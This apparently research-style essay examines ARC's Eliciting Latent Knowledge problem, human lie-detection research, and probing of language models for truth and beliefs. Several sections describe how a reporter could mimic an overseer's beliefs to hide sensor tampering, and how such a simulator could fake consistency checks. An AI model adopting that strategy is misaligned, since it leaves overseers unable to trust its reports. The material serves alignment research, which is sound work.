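The obvious response is to improve people's understanding. AI assistants could help the operator learn new facts, test hypotheses and design experiments, which ARC groups together as "doing science". Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for training such assistants safely, roughly by breaking a hard task into smaller ones until a person can judge the smallest directly. If all this works, as ARC assumes for the sake of argument, the operator can label examples of attacks that no unaided person would understand. A simulator of an unaided person will get those labels wrong, however thorough it is.

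The counterexample depends on the budget. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor, because developers might otherwise skip it. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge for much less money than science does, as in the comparison with protein folding. If the predictor cost $100 million to train, a developer might pay another $10 million to make it answer questions, while assistants that could explain everything the predictor knows might cost $1 billion. The developer would have to settle for assistants that can explain only part of it. A simulator of people with those assistants would match every label but miss tampering that relied on knowledge the assistants can't explain.

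A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post about ARC's contest, asked whether ARC considered the problem solved if cost did not matter. The reply was a guess that AI assistance would still fail without much more work, although the counterexamples would be weirder and less obvious.

Another commenter suggested starting with an evaluator who is easy to fool. Developers would punish the reporter for fooling this evaluator, then repeat the process with slightly stronger ones, hoping the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. ARC replied that the reporter might expect the stronger evaluators and simulate the strongest one from the start. The commenter objected that the reporter never sees that evaluator's judgments. But nobody can show a translator how the predictor's variables correspond to human ones, so it too must do something that training never demonstrates. ARC's reply is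 enough for a worst-case counterexample, but in ordinary training the simulator should still be at some disadvantage because it has to guess the abilities of an evaluator it has never encountered.

### Adopting the predictor's kind of knowledge

If gradient descent learns more per dollar than science does, perhaps people could adopt what it learns. Imitative generalization, which ARC also hoped to use for extracting a translator from a dishonest reporter, would work as follows:

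1. Developers define a space of possible changes to the overseer's model of the world.
2. They train a network to predict what forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change.
3. They search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty on changes that the person finds improbable.

The person then operates the vault and writes labels using the improved model. A simulator limited to what science could have discovered would get some of these labels wrong.

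This time the counterexample is that the model that forecasts best may not contain familiar concepts such as diamonds and robbers, so people may be unable to learn how transistors behave while keeping their idea of a diamond. Or the model may keep the old names and change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well but would be unable to label anything except the footage. A commenter on the contest post suggested a more mundane failure, in which matching a person's inferences is harder for a network than learning to make the forecasts itself.

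ARC doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. It compares the situation to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the running code, we might find the parts that correspond to everyday objects in a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we saw it. But ARC wants a general procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any model, and it doesn't have one. Until someone finds one, people still have to choose between a translator and a simulator that both fit everything they can check.

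### Simulating models of one's own size

Each of these steps increases the resources needed for simulation, but with a large enough predictor, translation could still need more. Christiano hoped to make the resources needed for simulation grow with the model. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he suggests doing this by adding more machine-learning systems to the training process. His two-process labeling scheme relied on the same obstacle, that a model cannot easily contain assistants as large as itself.

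As a rough example, suppose one pass through the model takes a trillion operations and the overseer consults assistants of the same size 10,000 times before writing a label. To replay that process, the model would need 10,000 times as much computation as a normal pass. The developer could still produce labels this way, since 10,000 of them would take 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 0.001 percent of a training run of 10<sup>25</sup>.

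One suggestion to ARC was to shrink the model rather than enlarge the overseer. The main model would have to build a miniature version of itself that could still make the predictions and answer the questions. A translator would only have to compress what it already does, while a simulator would have to fit the reasoning of a much larger overseer into a small model, and would presumably do it badly. The proposer recognized that imitating people might not be hard enough for this to work, and ARC thought its existing counterexamples applied to this idea too.

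The main objection to relying on large assistants is that a simulator can predict the overseer's answer without reproducing the steps that led to it. Christiano expected such a model to use some trick, such as working out the equilibrium of a game among several models like itself, and he didn't think this would necessarily take a huge number of bits. If two assistants debate whether a lock jammed, the simulator might predict the winner by judging which side has the better evidence, without generating the debate.

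Iterated amplification depends on shortcuts like this. Developers train each new model to produce in a single pass the answers that a person reached by consulting the previous model many times. If this training works well enough to produce useful assistants, that is evidence that a single pass can often predict an assisted overseer's answers.

The shortcut is not necessarily bad. Where the assistants would discover the truth, the quickest way to predict their verdict may be to look up what happened, as a translator does. The shortcut is dangerous when the assistants would all be fooled and the model can detect this. On balance, large assistants seem fairly good at ruling out simulators that replay the overseer's reasoning. They are much less effective at lengthening the simulator's description, because a pointer to the overseer's conclusion stays short.

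### Keeping the overseer hidden

Christiano's post is mainly about a different idea, stopping the model from learning much about people or how training works. If that worked completely, it would defeat the pointer argument.

In practice some information would leak, because a predictor that sees the vault's signs, doors and alarm panels can infer something about the concepts of the people who made them. A simulator could use these clues, but a translator might not be able to, so training might produce something between the two. Christiano thought a moderate amount of leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

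The labels also reveal information about the overseer, and developers can't withhold them from the reporter. Each one shows what the overseer concluded about a particular situation, and Christiano thought that training on them would provide enough information to infer how people model the world. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels can't fully determine either a simulator that builds its own model of the overseer, at 5.15 million bits, or a translator, at 8 million. Both reporters must get most of their content from somewhere else. Much of what people believe about cameras and thieves is a rough version of what the predictor already knows, so a reporter might assemble an approximate human model from the predictor's knowledge and use the labels to correct it.

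Developers would also struggle to tell whether they had hidden enough. The discussion of the post considers training a second network to extract facts about people from the predictor, and training the predictor to resist this. Given enough training, the second network could learn the facts from its own examples, so its success might not show that the predictor knows them. With little time or computation, it might miss facts that the predictor had learned and then disguised.

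More generally, Christiano distrusted any method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. Cryptographers call this security through obscurity, and they prefer systems that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything except a secret key. Christiano compared using large assistants to having such a key, because the model could know exactly how the overseer produces labels and still lack the compute to simulate the process. He granted that hiding information would defeat his particular arguments for expecting simulators, and he kept the idea as a last resort.

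ARC's practical advice includes a milder version. Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor can't reliably predict what the labelers can detect. In a more recent discussion of training models to confess, a commenter similarly argues that if a model has no information about how people will check its answers, a simulator has to predict the checks and may get this wrong, while a truthful model doesn't need to predict them.

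For example, suppose the overseer has floor scales as well as a camera, and the model has no data about the scales. On thefts that only the scales reveal, a simulator that gives even odds on whether the overseer has such a sensor loses one bit per label, while a translator loses nothing. But the simulator can soon learn from the labels that the overseer catches these thefts. It can then assume an overseer with every sensor it can represent, and it will give wrong answers only when the tampering defeats all of them.

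A proposal called "Withhold Material Information", also posted under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, would build in such a gap. Developers train a weak predictor on a camera feed that is blurry or covers only part of the room, and a strong predictor on a sharp feed that covers all of it. The reporter has to state what the weak predictor believes, but the people writing its labels have the strong predictor's help. A reporter that simulates someone watching the poor feed will get many labels wrong.

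The simulator could instead infer from the weak predictor's state what the good feed would show, and simulate someone watching it. This adds a step that a translator doesn't need, since the weak predictor has never had to produce the good feed. The step might take little computation, because the simulator only needs to infer what a viewer would notice rather than the whole picture. The simulator would again be wrong about tampering that fools both cameras.

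### Comparing answers across situations

Christiano and colleagues also propose running the predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns in the reporter's answers, rather than judging each answer separately. In the simplest case, two plans both involve tampering and lead to nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only where people could have seen it, the overseer has reason to suspect that the reporter is a simulator.

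ARC compares this with a result about interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover who may lie. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply at each point, which limits what the verifier can learn. The verifier can learn much more from two provers who can't communicate. Neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so they need a false story that holds up under every combination of questions. According to ARC, they generally can't find one even in exponential time, so honesty is the best policy for a much wider range of questions.

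A reporter that answers about one input, without knowing which other inputs the overseer will compare it with, is in a similar position to one of those provers. But in the theory, mathematicians design the questions and prove that they will expose any false story, while the SmartVault's overseer can only check whether the answers fit what people already believe about the world. ARC suspects that some false story will always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. People seem to need other principles to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before.

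Finding a false story might still take too much computation. But the amount needed would have to keep growing with the predictor, or lying would take less computation than translating once the predictor was large enough.

### A suspicious correlation

ARC works through one check using an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some set of inputs, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing looks wrong.

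Some plans for the vault have a property X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory and help to take over the camera. The predictor takes this into account and gives tampering a 49 percent probability when a plan has X. People can notice X but don't know that it matters, so their estimate stays at 1 percent. The predictor and people both put the chance of stopping the robber at 1 percent and treat it as independent of tampering.

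The diamond looks safe if either event happens. Given X, the predictor therefore expects it to look safe with probability

0.49 + 0.01 − 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.4951,

while people expect 0.0199. The simulator combines the predictor's forecast of the footage with the human interpretation of it. When the diamond looks safe, a person thinks tampering has a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or about 50 percent, and gives the same figure for a successful defense. The probability of both is 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.5 percent. Multiplying each figure by 0.4951 gives the simulator's overall probabilities. (ARC's report prints 0.5 percent for both events together, which is the figure before this multiplication.)

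| Event, given X | Overseer's own estimate | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 1% | 49% | 24.9% |
| Robber stopped | 1% | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.01% | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.01% | 0.49% | 6.2% |

The simulator reports the two events together about 1/25 as often as it would if they were independent, because either event is enough to explain the footage and a person who accepts one no longer needs the other. The translator's answers don't show this pattern.

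To use this in training, developers would ask the reporter four yes-or-no questions about many inputs: whether the plan has property X, whether anyone tampered with the sensors, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. If the diamond looks safe more often than people expect given X, a simulator's answers should show a negative correlation between tampering and safety. If it looks safe less often, the correlation should be positive. Developers would penalize whichever correlation they expect from a simulator.

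Real events can be correlated too, as a commenter on the report pointed out. Suppose the vault has resources for only one of the two actions, and X makes each 25 percent likely. The translator correctly reports that they never happen together, which gives a correlation of −0.33. The simulator's correlation is −0.32, so the translator gets a slightly larger penalty. ARC agreed that this could happen, for instance if someone in the environment wanted it to. It expected such cases to be rare, since events in the world should be more positively correlated than people expect about as often as they are more negatively correlated.

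### Faking the correlation

A simulator could learn to pass this check. It would start with the usual human interpretation, look for pairs of events likely to show a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers to offset that correlation without changing what they imply about the footage. It could even overcorrect and look more consistent than the translator. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this would defeat consistency checks in general.

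Most of this work depends only on the human model, so the computation it requires stays fixed as the predictor grows. The exception is finding out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe given X. The direct way is to run the predictor on many inputs where X holds, which could be slower than translating.

ARC answers that the simulator could use an intermediate model to find the errors in human expectations. If the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10<sup>12</sup>*N*, the intermediate model could have size 2*N*. If running a model takes computation proportional to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model would take about 2,000*N* units of computation. If translation takes 0.1 percent as much computation as the predictor, it would take 10<sup>9</sup>*N* units, or 500,000 times as much as those thousand runs.

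A commenter doubted that such a small model would be good enough. It might capture the memory trick but not some far stranger attack that the full predictor captures. On inputs involving the stranger attack, the simulator couldn't work out which way to adjust its answers and would fail the check. Developers should then be able to set the penalties so that the translator scores better than the simulator.

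ARC replied that the simulator would do only slightly worse on consistency and would make up for it by being faster and simpler. When the commenter asked why a model of size 2*N* should catch most of the errors, ARC answered that the enormous predictor may not be much better at predicting, and that even a rough estimate of how wrong people are is enough to remove most of the correlation. The largest correlations should also come from the largest human errors, which a slightly better model is most likely to detect.

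This seems plausible on average across ordinary situations but less so in the cases that matter most. The dangerous attacks are the ones that only the full predictor understands, and for those the intermediate model may predict the same footage that people would.

The simulator could also memorize the direction of each error during training. If recording one property and its direction takes 100 bits, recording 10,000 of them takes a million. That would bring a simulator of 5.15 million bits to 6.15 million, which is still less than the 8 million bits of the translator in earlier examples. Memorized corrections would not cover an attack that first appeared after training, so developers would benefit from continuing to run the checks on new plans. But they could do this only for properties that people can notice.

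ARC considered making consistency an absolute priority and using speed and length only to break ties. It thought this would soon have problems because people are wrong about some real correlations, so a simulator could score better on consistency than truthful answers would. ARC was not sure its counterexample would still work if someone found a check on which the translator always got the best expected score, but suspected that it would.

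### Why the answers are consistent

The approach that most excited ARC in 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the predictor links the two facts. In the easiest case, each fact has its own neuron and a large weight connects them, so the explanation is short. A simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. Explaining why the search succeeds requires showing that the predictor produces the right patterns in the footage and that the simulator turns those patterns into the expected answers.

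Developers could therefore train reporters together with explanations of their consistency, and prefer the reporters with simpler explanations. Or they could treat consistency as evidence that a reporter has matched the predictor's variables to the right human concepts. If the prior chance of a correct match is one in a million, the evidence would have to be more than a million times as likely under a correct match as under a random one to make a correct match more likely than not. A simulator's consistency would be weak evidence, because a search for consistent stories would produce it whether or not the match was correct.

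Unlike the checks on answers, this test would be hard to pass by learning what the overseer wants to see, because the explanation would then trace back to the reporter's own reasoning about training. ARC described the idea as pretty vague and had no good account of what a reason is or how training would use one.

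## What studies of human lying show about the cost of lying

The extra-step argument and the case for training models to confess both resemble the view that lying takes people more effort than telling the truth. Psychologists call this view the cognitive-load account of lying and have tested it in well over a hundred experiments. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* explains that a liar must invent a story that fits everything the listener knows or may learn, remember it for later, watch the listener for signs of suspicion, and hold back the truth.

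The most elaborate version is the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory, which divides lying into four stages. Suppose a guard asks a thief about last night. The thief remembers being in the vault (activation), decides not to admit it (decision), makes up an evening at home (construction), and tells the guard this story while trying to look calm (action). An honest witness only has to remember and speak. The theory predicts that rehearsal makes a lie easier and that an entrenched truth makes it harder.

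### Reaction times

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 experiments with 3,307 participants. Each experiment timed the same people lying and telling the truth on a computer, with at least 20 answers of each kind. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. Experiments with weak results are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the average effect from 1.26 to 1.05 standard deviations. With the corrected effect, about 85 percent of people in a typical experiment would be slower when lying, if the differences in response time follow a normal distribution.

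Lies were not significantly faster than truthful answers in any of the 114 experiments. The researchers had excluded one experiment in which lies were faster, because its result was an extreme outlier. In that experiment, all the lies were "no" answers, and "no" was nine times as common as "yes".

How much longer lying took depended on the task. In the Concealed Information Test, people press "no" for a series of items, including one they recognize, such as their own first name. The lie took 49 milliseconds longer than the truthful answers. In the Sheffield Lie Test, people answer each question truthfully or falsely depending on its color, and lying took 180 milliseconds longer.

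Neither task requires much invention, since lying only means pressing the other button. Much of the gap between lying and telling the truth probably arises because the true answer interferes with the false one. In one experiment that Suchotzki and colleagues describe, people pointed a game controller at their answer, and when they lied, their arms first veered toward the true answer.

Lying takes even longer when people have to invent the lie. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed people a colored square and had them name its color or claim it was a different one. The extra time needed to lie was greater when people could choose among two or three false colors than when there was only one. It was smaller when they decided for themselves whether to lie, so experiments that tell people when to lie may overstate the delay.

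The gap is also much harder to find in conversation. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews found gaps of 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, neither significant. A third, which *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites, combined 41 studies and found a small but reliable effect of 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute the weak results to stopwatch timing and too few measurements, but they acknowledge that their own finding may not extend to face-to-face interviews.

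People can also hide the difference in response time between lying and telling the truth. In 17 studies that taught participants how to beat the test, the average difference was 0.13 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that lying had become easier, because one of the tricks was to slow down when telling the truth.

### Adding mental load

If lying already takes up much of a person's attention, making an interview more demanding should impair liars more than honest people. The psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues built an interview method on this idea. Interviewers make the task harder, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. They also ask unexpected questions and encourage people to say more. Vrij, Fisher and Blank evaluated the method in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a meta-analysis that included 14 direct comparisons with standard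 interviews. They reported that it gave better results than standard interviews and classified 71 percent of statements correctly.

Critics reanalyzed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* reports that they also found the most favorable results in the least reliable data. According to the same review, the most promising of the three techniques is encouraging people to say more. Liars avoid detail because it makes the story hard to manage and might expose them, so this technique depends partly on the risk of contradiction. One study of telling things backwards is titled *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*.

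*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments with 792 participants to test how mental load affects reaction times. Most of the experiments imposed the load by giving people a second task, such as remembering a string of letters. Without the load, truthful answers took 1,019 milliseconds and lies took 1,205. With it, truthful answers took 1,054 and lies took 1,201. The load narrowed the gap from 186 to 147 milliseconds, almost entirely by slowing truthful answers.

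Load significantly widened the gap in only two of the 21 experiments and narrowed it in eight. The narrowing appeared mainly in unpublished work, so its size is uncertain, but the experiments show little sign of the widening that the theory predicted. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that load interferes with retrieving the true answer. These results are also a reason for caution about speed penalties, because a shortage of resources need not hurt dishonesty more, even if honesty normally takes less work.

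### Practiced and prepared lies

Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, gave 42 students the Sheffield Lie Test before, during and after a training phase. During training, one group lied in 75 percent of its answers, another in 50 percent and a third in 25 percent. The researchers produced these proportions by drilling the first group in lying and the third in telling the truth on one set of questions. On a second set, everyone lied half the time throughout. The table shows how many milliseconds longer it took to lie than to tell the truth.

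| Lies during training | Mixed questions, before | Mixed, during | Mixed, after | Drilled questions, before | Drilled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

Frequent lying made lies much quicker, even on the mixed questions. Once the frequent lying stopped, lies stayed quick only on the drilled questions, which the first group had answered falsely an average of six times each during training. The groups were small, and the evidence for this lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for the temporary one.

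A prepared alibi may even make lying faster than telling the truth. In a 2017 experiment by Foerster, Wirth and colleagues, people answered questions about a mission for which they had an alibi. They were slower to give true answers than false ones, and took a less direct path to them. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, mentions two possible explanations: the alibi might weaken the memory of the truth, or it might become so strong that it comes to mind first. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) also found that people answered faster on questions that required a lie, while a control group that answered honestly was equally fast on all of them.

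In other experiments, lies remained slower than truthful answers. Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005), in *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity*, found that lies were slower whether or not people were prepared to deceive. In *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution*, the gap did not systematically grow or shrink over the session. The kind of practice may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Repeating the same false answer makes that answer faster to give, but being ready to lie, or lying about something new each time, may not make lying faster.

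### What people choose when they can't think it over

In most of these experiments, researchers tell people when to lie. In others, they let people choose, but restrict their time or attention to see whether honesty or lying comes more naturally. This second design is closer to a speed penalty, because it tests whether limited thinking favors one over the other.

In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. Shalvi and colleagues found in 2012 that time pressure increased cheating. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues challenged this in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* (2013). Shalvi's group replied in *Honesty requires time* that the new study had changed too much of the design, for example by having people make many decisions instead of one. In *Limited capacity to lie*, 173 people played a similar game under high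 or low mental load. Only those under low load reported suspiciously high numbers for the roll that determined their pay.

Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, tried to reconcile such results by combining 73 experiments with a total of 12,711 participants. Pushing people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46 percent when the only victim was something abstract, such as the research budget, but had no significant effect when another person would lose out. The researchers suggested that an intuitive concern for others cancels the temptation to lie.

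A newer test does not support that explanation. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered online die-rolling experiment with 764 people. With a 13-second limit, 27 percent cheated, compared with 25 percent without one, a difference that was not significant. More people cheated when another participant stood to lose money (30 percent) than when nobody did (22 percent), the opposite of what the theory would suggest. The software recorded the rolls, and some participants may have suspected this.

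Cheng and colleagues also cite two preregistered replications from 2020 as evidence against the original finding about time pressure. They add that many of the experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis used methods that have replicated poorly, such as first tiring people's self-control. Bartoš (2024) examined the quality of research in this field in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*. There is currently no good reason to think that limiting people's time makes them more honest.

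### How a simulator differs from a liar

A human liar usually retrieves the truth and then does extra work to avoid telling it. An overseer simulator works out what the overseer would conclude from the footage, and may never retrieve what happened. If it doesn't, it has no truth to hold back and doesn't have to decide whether to reveal it. It also doesn't have to remember a story, because it can work out each answer again from the same footage.

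Construction is the only one of the four stages that clearly applies to the simulator, but a liar chooses among many possible stories, while the simulator computes the one answer the overseer would give. Computing that answer can take a lot of inference, but the button-pressing experiments hardly measure that kind of work.

The simulator is more like a tour guide who has told visitors the same legend about a castle for 20 years and has never checked it against the archives. The guide tells it fluently, and doing a second task at the same time would not make the legend harder to tell than a true story. A more relevant experiment would compare how long people take to state a fact with how long they take to state what a less informed person believes about it. The lying studies described here do not make that comparison.

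Practice weakens the analogy further. Giving six false answers per question seems to have been enough to remove most of the delay in people, and a reporter may train on millions of examples. Practice doesn't favor the simulator over the translator, because both learn from the same labels and get the same amount of practice. But it does make an unpracticed liar's hesitation a poor guide to how much computation either reporter would need.

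Honesty is also unusually easy in these experiments. Someone who hears the question "Did you drink water?" already thinks in terms of water and drinking. An AI's translator may have to connect the question to variables that resemble no human concept. A doctor explaining why a treatment failed faces a slightly similar problem, since a familiar but wrong explanation may be much quicker to give than the correct one. Experiments on simple facts provide little evidence about the difficulty of making this connection, which is the main reason ARC expects translation to require a lot of computation in large models.

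### When the comparison would hold

The analogy with human lying is closer for a model that computes the truth anyway and would report it unless something intervened. In people, being asked a question seems to bring the truth to mind. The SmartVault's predictor also represents the theft, but a separate reporter need not read that part of the predictor's state. If a single network both predicts events and answers questions, the truth might affect its answers by default, and replacing it with the overseer's belief would take an extra step. But the overseer's belief might equally be the default, and then honesty would take the extra step, as it seems to for people with a well-learned alibi.

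Truthful reporting would also have an advantage if false stories were hard to keep consistent. A person who invents an evening at home has to make sure every new detail fits the others. An AI that predicts its overseer's beliefs avoids much of this work, because convincing fake footage shows a coherent scene, and a deceived viewer's beliefs about it will mostly fit together. Staying consistent is harder when the overseer compares answers across many situations, as in ARC's checks.

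Finally, the questioner must be free to ask unexpected questions. Someone who has rehearsed an alibi about dinner with a friend may not have prepared an answer about who sat nearest the door. A simulator with a complete model of the overseer can work out what the overseer would believe about any such detail. Unexpected questions would catch it only if the overseer could check the answers against something the simulator had not accounted for, such as a hidden sensor. A simulator that had learned only the overseer's usual answers would be easier to catch, because an unfamiliar question might require inference it had not learned.

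## How cheaply truth and predicted belief can be read from language models

A language model is easier to study than a human liar because researchers can record all its activations as it reads a text. They can then test how hard it is to read from those activations what is true, and how hard it is to read what somebody believes. If one is much easier to read than the other, that is some evidence about which reporter would be simpler to attach to the model.

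### What a probe measures

Researchers usually run this test with a linear probe. They show a model many statements, such as "the diamond is in the room", and record its activations at one layer, often at the last word. Each statement then has a list of numbers, *a*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

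where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, while the model itself stays as it was. The researchers then score the probe on new statements.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in some form, but not how hard it was to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, illustrated this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They also trained probes on arbitrary labels, giving each word the same label every time, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. At the lowest layer, probes got 96.3 percent of the arbitrary labels right and 93.7 percent of the real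 ones, so judging by accuracy alone would suggest that the arbitrary labels were easier to read.

Other measures better reflect the resources required. Researchers can count the labels a probe needs to reach a given accuracy, or find the smallest probe that reaches it. The layer at which a fact becomes readable also reflects running time. In a model with 80 equal layers, a fact that is readable at layer 20 has taken a quarter of the computation the model does for a word.

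Minimum-description-length probing combines accuracy and effort in a single number. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The receiver also needs the probe, so with the ideal code described earlier the total is

L = L(probe) − Σ log<sub>2</sub> P(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *a*<sub>*i*</sub>),

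where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the label for activations *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. Voita and Titov estimate this in two ways. The variational code charges for the weights directly, and charges less for weights that don't have to be precise. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A probe that learns from few labels soon makes the remaining ones cheap to send.

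The arbitrary labels took more bits to encode than the real labels under both codes. At the lowest layer, the variational code took 267,000 bits for the arbitrary labels and 163,000 for the real ones. The online code took 302,000 bits for the arbitrary labels and 173,000 for the real ones.

In a smaller example with invented numbers, one probe reads whether the diamond is in the room, and another reads whether a guard believes it is. Each has 1,600 yes-or-no labels and ends up 95 percent accurate.

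| Labels already sent | Labels in the next block | Truth probe (bits per label) | Belief probe (bits per label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total bits** | | **570** | **860** |

If both sides had started with the finished probe, either set of labels would have taken 480 bits to send. Voita and Titov treat the bits beyond 480 as the number needed to describe the probe itself, which is 90 for truth and 380 for belief.

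This is close to the quantity in Hubinger's comparison, which is the number of bits a reporter's last step needs once the predictor is available. It is an upper estimate because a better probe might need fewer bits. Researchers still use the method, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but the studies of truth and belief described below mostly report accuracy or similar scores.

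### Reading the truth

Some of the early work tried to find the truth without labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed taking a statement and its negation and searching for a probe whose two probabilities add up to one. If the probe gives the statement *p*<sub>+</sub> and the negation *p*<sub>−</sub>, the search minimizes

(*p*<sub>+</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub> − 1)² + min(*p*<sub>+</sub>, *p*<sub>−</sub>)²,

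averaged over many pairs. The last term rules out a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The finished probe divides statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, so in principle one further bit is enough to settle the matter.

Consistency under negation can't separate a translator, which reports the truth, from a simulator, which predicts its overseer's beliefs, because those beliefs are consistent in the same way. Someone who believes that the diamond is in the room will reject the statement that it is not. Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023 that methods that search for this consistency can pick up other prominent features, including the opinion of a character in the text. If these methods had worked reliably, finding the truth would have taken very little effort.

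*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, also from 2023, mostly used labels to train its probes. Its 96 models were made from eight open models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and they gave true answers with Alice and mistaken ones with Bob. For example, in addition problems, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a true item above a false one, so chance is 0.5. They then took the gap in score between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it each probe recovered.

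When trained on Alice's contexts and tested on Bob's, the best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores. When trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 percent, with a score of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Burns's method recovered 54 percent in the same test, but only 15 percent when it searched all the data instead of the easy questions.

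In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe can therefore fit the labels by tracking either the truth or the model's output, much as a reporter can fit an overseer's labels by either reporting the truth or predicting the overseer's beliefs. Where the two differed, probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output. This is encouraging for truthful reporting, but Bob's errors follow short rules, so Bob is a poor stand-in for an overseer with a whole model of the world.

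Later studies report high accuracy on simple statements. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues reached 94 percent in 2024 by reading layer 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and reached about 96 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. When they tested probes on a type of statement left out of training, the ranking score was 0.85 at the layer they chose and 0.70 two layers later.

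That drop matters because a probe for one familiar type of statement is easy to build, but a translator has to cover everything the overseer might ask about. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work by Orgad and colleagues that also found that signals of truthfulness generalize poorly across datasets. If each new subject needs its own correction, the code for truth grows with the number of subjects, as Christiano assumes in his pointer argument.

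It is also unclear what these probes measure. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that they may capture the model's own judgment of what is true, which can be wrong. This is hardly a defect for ELK, since a translator is supposed to report what the predictor represents. A greater worry is that other people's claims may affect the probes' results. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models false facts through prompts or further training, and truth probes often classified those facts as true. *Not One Belief* also cites a dialogue experiment in which one model's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether something was true.

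### Reading what someone else believes

Most studies of predicted belief use stories in which a character misses something. In a typical story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers add a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and train one probe to read whether it is true and another to read whether Noor believes it.

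Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could identify the truth, and the best of these heads were in the middle layers. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's belief, but those on one group in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

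*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer et al., 2024) extended the comparison to 12 models from two families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could generally read the truth from the first layers, but the character's belief only from the intermediate ones. Accuracy rose with model size and, especially in smaller models, with fine-tuning. To check that the probes weren't just memorizing, the researchers shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also compressed the activations to a few dimensions and kept most of the accuracy, which suggests that fairly small probes are enough.

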